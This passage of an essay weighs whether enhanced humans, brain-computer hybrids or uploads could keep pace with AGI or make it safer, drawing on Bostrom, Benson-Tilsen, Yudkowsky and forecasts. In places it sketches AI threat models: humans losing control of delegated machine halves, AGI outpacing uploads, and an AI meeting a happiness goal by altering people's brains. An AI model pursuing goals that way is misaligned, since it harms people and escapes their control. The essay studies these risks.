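A better machine hardly helps once the brain is the slow part. The formula assumes that the steps come one after another, so it underestimates the gain when people can divide up the work. One person could supervise a hundred projects at once, although each would get a hundredth of that person's attention.

### Speed or control

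People who rely on hybrids therefore lose most of the machine's speed if they take part in every decision, and lose control if they delegate nearly everything. If a hybrid is defending a computer network against an AGI that acts every millisecond, and its human half needs half a second to approve a countermeasure, the AGI makes 500 more moves before the hybrid answers the first. The hybrid may win if its machine half responds by itself, but the human is then no longer controlling the defense.

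Company directors control large organisations while making very few of the decisions, but they oversee people who think at about the directors' speed, mostly share their basic motives, and do work an auditor can check. A person might control the machine half of a hybrid in the same way, but the machine would have these qualities only if somebody had already made its goals fit its owner's, which is the alignment problem again. If that problem were solved, a person with a machine half would be fairly safe, but so would a person using a separate AGI.

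Musk suggests that people might remain useful to AI as a "source of will". He says the cortex, the planning part of the brain, is much smarter than the older limbic system, which produces basic drives, but works largely to satisfy it. Phones and computers already form another layer that serves both, and AI could likewise try to make the human limbic system happy. The example shows that a less intelligent part can direct a more intelligent one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in the same bodies and depend on each other to survive, and an AI would have no such tie unless its designers built one. Making the limbic system happy is also a poor goal to give a powerful machine, because the machine could meet it by altering people's brains.

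The AI in a brain-computer interface would also affect what its user appeared to want. In *Investing in Merge Labs*, OpenAI expects the new interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. When the signal is unclear, the AI has to guess, and a user making thousands of choices a minute cannot check the guesses.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts one side of the dilemma into mathematics. Let Φ be the processing capacity of the user's brain. Kitamura assumes that a choice is authentically the user's only if that brain does the processing that settles it. The machine can help, but the brain has to handle everything that passes between the two, so this flow cannot exceed Φ either. If g measures how much authentic choosing the user can do, then

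g(Φ, flow) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The right-hand side stays the same however powerful the machine becomes. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which Peter Turney would have rejected because he counted a closely linked brain and computer as one entity. On his view, the machine's choices would be the user's by definition, but that would not reassure anyone else if the fused mind had dangerous goals.

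Kitamura proposes enlarging the brain itself with organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest something similar in reply to de Garis, and it is the best answer to the dilemma. A prosthesis could share the brain's basic architecture and integrate with it gradually. Surgeons might add a small module, wait while the brain learned to use it and the module took on the person's habits and preferences, and then add another. The person would grow into the larger mind, without a foreign program making decisions for them.

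No one has built such a prosthesis. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible early step. Neurons grown outside the body would lie on the cortex and grow into it, and a device would read them with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. These neurons would connect the brain to the device without adding capacity for thought, and a patent does not show that the method works.

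Even if brains could be joined to computers perfectly, this would do more to protect people's values than to help them keep pace with AGI. The biological brain would still run at biological speed. Electronic modules could run faster, but they would have to wait for the brain or proceed without its input. Gradual integration would also take time, during which the AGI would keep improving.

### Whether hybrids would keep human values

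The argument for keeping pace with AGI also assumes that enhanced people would use their position to protect what people value. They might instead abuse their power, or enhancement might cause value drift, a change in what a person or population cares about. Cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick expected cyborgs to develop "cyborg values" of their own. Sotala and Yampolskiy think value drift is most likely when the added programs are very unlike a brain, but they acknowledge that smaller differences might also cause it.

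Bostrom imagines a more extreme outcome, in which people hand over one skill after another to external modules that are not conscious, until they no longer experience anything. The modules would make their users so effective that people without modules could not compete.

There is no direct evidence that joining brains to computers would change people's values. An implant in the motor cortex that moves a cursor gives little idea of what a device involved in planning or desire would do. Values also change from one generation to the next without disaster. But competition makes such change more likely, however the devices affect the mind. If keeping their values intact slows people down, the hybrids who keep pace with AGI will tend to be those who gave up the most of their original values. The argument for enhancement relies on these same people to protect everyone else.

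### Whether uploads would do better

Uploading removes the slow biological part, and operators could copy an upload as easily as they could copy an AGI. In one method Bostrom describes, technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer.

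Bostrom expects the first brain emulations to be crude, each producing "a distorted human-ish mind". Benson-Tilsen explains that the distortion might affect values in particular because the structures beneath the cortex, which have a lot to do with what people want, are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Researchers also know little about processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and thinking depends on them. An early emulation might therefore reason well but want strange things.

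Research on uploading could also produce AGI before an upload, since a partial understanding of the brain may be enough to build a machine based on its principles. Yudkowsky compares uploading to upgrading a living bird until it can carry passengers, which would be harder than learning the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy instead compare it to copying a sturdy house, which someone who knows no architecture may find easier than designing one.

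If uploads did come first, they might control the first AGIs for a while. Uploads could also improve themselves, testing changes on copies and restoring the original when a change failed. But the AGIs would probably overtake the uploads, because brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, whereas engineers have to make an AGI's software modifiable to work on it.

Values among uploads would also drift through selective copying. The economist Robin Hanson argues that employers would mostly copy good workers who agreed to it, so most uploads would soon descend from people who did not mind being copied, or being deleted as long as another copy survived.

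On Hans Moravec's view, uploaded minds could keep up with AGI only by ceasing to be human, so uploading would at most delay the point at which humans fall behind. It might not even do that, because he expected AGI to arrive before uploading.

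## Whether smarter people would make AGI safer

Smarter people might prepare better for AGI, even if they could not keep up with it. In his 2014 article on paths to superintelligence, Bostrom suggests that people should first enhance their own biology and improve their institutions. He admits that this would bring superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thinks that, on balance, it would be better for "a more competent breed of human" to oversee the transition.

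### Less time, better used

Bostrom gives the full argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer we stay in it. For example, each year without a defence against asteroids adds another year's chance of an impact. A step risk comes from a transition, and hurrying does little to reduce it, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

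The danger from a step risk depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step. Enhancement would speed up technological progress, leaving people less time to prepare, but it would also make them better at preparing. Bostrom thinks whether this helps on balance depends on the problem. If nations had to learn to live without war, they would need years of experience, and faster progress would only bring the danger closer. He argues that alignment depends more on foresight and theory, since nobody can practise on a superintelligence before one exists.

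If enhancement sped up all research equally, people would do the same amount of alignment work before AGI arrived, only in fewer years. Bostrom expects a better result, because AI advances largely through experiment, where time can make up for a lack of brilliance, while progress on alignment may require exceptional ability. Smarter people are also more likely to see that alignment needs work, and they would be better at applying whatever progress they had made by the time AGI arrived.

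How much better alignment has to do depends on how far behind it starts. Suppose that at present rates AGI is A years away and a solution to alignment is S years away. If enhancement makes AGI research α times faster and alignment research σ times faster, alignment comes first only if

σ/α > S/A

If AGI is 20 years away and solving alignment would take 60, doubling the speed of both shortens these times to 10 and 30 years, so AGI still arrives 20 years before alignment is solved. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as it speeds up AGI development. Bostrom's reasons suggest that the ratio is above one, but they don't show that it is as high as three. A partial solution to alignment might still make the transition to AGI less dangerous.

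### The case for more brainpower

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen defends human intelligence amplification (HIA), the field he works in. He partly defers to Yudkowsky, who favours HIA, and also applies Bostrom's reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AGI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so raising it probably reduces the risk. He acknowledges that this is not really a proof.

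Benson-Tilsen's first answer is open to doubt. If nobody were better at mathematics than the average person is now, people would probably not build AGI for a very long time, if ever. The present level of ability may also be special because, as he notes elsewhere, laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in ability could happen too fast for them to adapt again.

Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that it takes more ideas to build an AGI that does good than one that causes havoc, just as it takes more knowledge to operate on a patient than to cut one open. People who just want to build some AGI can also fail many times and learn from each attempt, while people who want a safe one may not survive their first failure and so have to get it right by thinking. If good outcomes need more new ideas than bad ones, extra brainpower should help safety most. Nobody yet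 knows how to align an AGI, or how to persuade nearly everyone not to build one for a century, and he blames a shortage of ideas for both.

He adds that if millions of geniuses were curing diseases, there would be less reason to build AGI. But in a later piece, *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, he concedes that this effect is probably not very large, because many AI developers want money, power or status.

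### Why AGI research might gain more

In January 2026 Benson-Tilsen published the opposing case, *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He doesn't believe every argument in it, though he says some give him "real pause". He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because reserving it for people of good character would be mostly unworkable and morally fraught. Enhanced people would then choose their own careers, and many might choose AGI.

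He divides AGI research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research scales up existing ideas in large training runs, which need data centres that governments can find. Blue research looks for new ideas and needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. Enhancement would speed up Blue research more, because Blue research depends more on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate. Red research groups have the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people, and already attract plenty of staff despite public warnings about the danger.

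Alignment research may benefit less than AI development from the same talent. AI developers can see whether an experiment worked, and can combine a new training method with many existing designs, so many people can work in parallel. Progress in alignment often means discovering that a whole class of solutions fails. Newcomers have to understand those failures before they can contribute, and extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work.

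Benson-Tilsen concludes that AI companies can use large numbers of somewhat smarter people, while alignment mainly benefits from a few who are extremely smart. If so, a gain of 7 IQ points could increase the risk from AGI even if a gain of 50 would reduce it. Clinics already sell the weaker kind of enhancement.

Regulation might benefit least from cognitive enhancement. Campaigners have to explain the danger, and legislators need time to understand it and negotiate. Few of these adults would be enhanced, since the most likely methods work only on embryos. If only the researchers speed up, regulators may at some point lose all control over them.

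Enhancement may also raise IQ without raising wisdom, because scientists can only select for what they can measure. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. In his earlier piece, he argued that judgement is a difficult mental task, so greater intelligence should improve it. That is plausible, but it makes his position hard to refute, because even poor judgement by intelligent people can be treated as a reason to increase intelligence further.

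### Whether clever people see the danger

The behaviour of very intelligent people today offers a rough test. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's list estimates that 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and says that almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk, citing the mathematician Terence Tao as one who isn't. The commenter accepts that they might not have thought about AI ten years ago, but says this is no longer an excuse. The commenter concludes that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

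The figure of 11 million assumes a worldwide average IQ of 100, and another participant calls it a large overestimate. An average of 90 would give about one million. The objection doesn't depend on the number, but almost nobody with an average IQ works on AI risk either, and the comment lacks the figures needed to tell whether the share rises with intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen replies that he is still thinking about the question, but he expects enhancement to be valuable. He thinks the objection also makes it important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to raise enhanced children in a community that reasons well. He argues elsewhere that if enough people are enhanced, some will happen to be wise and persistent too.

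Simply having more very able people would not help, however. If ten of them work on building AGI for every one who works on making it safe, having ten times as many would leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio improves only if greater intelligence makes people more likely to see the danger. Benson-Tilsen expects that it would, arguing that sufficiently smart researchers would realise that AGI could kill them too, and that less able colleagues would find it hard to carry on if nearly everyone smarter told them to stop. He admits that very smart people can also deceive themselves. Present evidence cannot show how people well above today's range of intelligence would behave.

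### Whether enhancement would arrive in time

In the same discussion, Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could produce strong genetic methods within five to ten years. The first children would then be born between about 2032 and 2037 and turn 20 in the 2050s. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) gives a longer estimate of 40 to 50 years or more for the whole process, including 15 to 30 years before the methods are in wide use and at least 20 more for the children to grow up.

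Benson-Tilsen doubts that enhancing adults would be any quicker. Geneticists can learn from the genomes of people already alive, but a scientist trying to enhance an adult brain has to invent a treatment and wait perhaps a year for one result from one volunteer. Animal experiments help little, because no test of animal intelligence carries over well to people. He expects this research to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

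Recent forecasts put AGI much earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median estimate, 2040 for full automation, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month. On Patel's forecast, AGI would arrive before the first strongly enhanced baby is born, and on Erdil's, when the oldest enhanced child is about eight.

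Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but thinks people should not be confident that it will. He argues that present AI systems get most of their abilities from human examples and are still poor at producing new concepts. That argument is weaker now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind.

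His other argument is that enhancement is worth pursuing even if it will probably come too late. Suppose that AGI has a fixed chance h of arriving in any year, that its arrival means disaster, and that enhanced people will end the danger once they are ready. The chance of lasting t years without AGI is (1 − h)^t, so having those people ready in year 40 instead of year 50 improves the odds of survival by

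(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

Benson-Tilsen works this out for yearly chances of 5% and 10%, and the same formula gives the other rows.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Years until AGI is as likely as not | Chance of no AGI for 30 years | Gain from being ready in year 40, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 74% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 34 | 55% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 | 21% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 | 4% | 1.0 point |
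| 16% | 4 | 0.5% | 0.1 points |

Erdil's median corresponds roughly to the 5% row. Patel's forecast is close to the 16% row if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Benson-Tilsen considers even one percentage point very valuable when the danger is human extinction. But these gains are upper limits, because enhanced people might fail. If they had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the gain in the 5% row would fall to about one point.

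### Halting AGI first

Lowering the yearly chance of AGI would help much more than speeding up enhancement. Cutting it from 10% to 1% would raise the chance of going 30 years without AGI from 4% to 74%. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, whose book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore want to shut down frontier AI development first and enhance people during the halt. On the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say the plan cannot run alongside AI development because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades, too slow to win a race against it. They also reject the hope that enhanced people could keep pace with AI. On the same site, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares such people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T.

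They think today's researchers could not reliably tell whether they had solved alignment, just as alchemists often wrongly believed they were close to making gold. Such mistakes usually do limited harm, but a mistaken belief that a superintelligence was safe could kill everyone. Researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own biases and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. In a post quoted in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky doubts that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough without enhancement, because existing institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work.

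More intelligence may help people find solutions without making them much better at recognising false ones. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity largely by thought, with little evidence to guide him. But he also spent his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked, which makes him an awkward model for how smarter people would make AGI safer.

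Enhanced people could themselves become a danger. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* imagines producing ten million people a year with IQs of 300 or more for $1 trillion, and argues that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Developers can copy an AI, pause it, restore an earlier version and inspect its internal activity, but they can't do any of this with a person. Testing how genes affect character would take about twenty years per experiment.

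Yudkowsky and Soares propose a smaller programme in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal to biotechnology researchers. They describe people as "pre-aligned" because people share basic motives. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution, though they accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry. These precautions suit adults better than embryos, since nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic. A genetic programme would have to raise many children and later recruit the altruistic ones, and the rest would be free to use their abilities as they liked.

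The halt would also have to last at least 35 years, to allow for five to ten years of biotechnology, twenty years of childhood and a decade or more of research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause and proposes a much shorter wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If AGI were five years away, waiting 90 days for each of five new models would delay it by about fifteen months.

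*Superintelligence Strategy A Pragmatic Path to Doom* quotes a 2025 strategy paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan". Benson-Tilsen supports a ban but hopes only to stop Red research, since Blue research doesn't need a large data centre. New ideas would therefore keep accumulating during the halt and make AGI easier to build in secret, so the yearly chance of AGI would rise instead of staying at 1%. He still argues that a pause needs a purpose, because otherwise people will face the same problem when it ends.

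A long halt also exposes people to other state risks. Bostrom thought that a decade's delay would add very little danger, but the halt might last four times as long. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to his book, reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that waiting may be more dangerous than he supposed. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must prevent nearly all of those stars from producing one. If that obstacle usually comes at about humanity's present stage, it is probably not a hostile AGI, which would also spread visibly. However, the obstacle may lie in humanity's past. For example, life may almost never begin, in which case the absence of visible civilisations is not evidence about the dangers of waiting.

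AI might shorten the halt by speeding up enhancement. *Biological superintelligence*, an EA Forum post, suggests using systems more capable than GPT-4 but short of AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares also see a possible role for AI built specifically for biotechnology. Such tools could shorten the research, but not the time children take to grow up. If strong genetic methods were ready by 2028, the first enhanced children would turn 20 in about 2049.

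AI could save more time by finding a way to enhance adults. But a system that could quickly solve problems that Benson-Tilsen expects to take people decades might itself be close to AGI, which the halt is supposed to prevent. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* would build an aligned superintelligence first and use it to develop enhancement. That would require people to solve alignment with the intelligence they have now.
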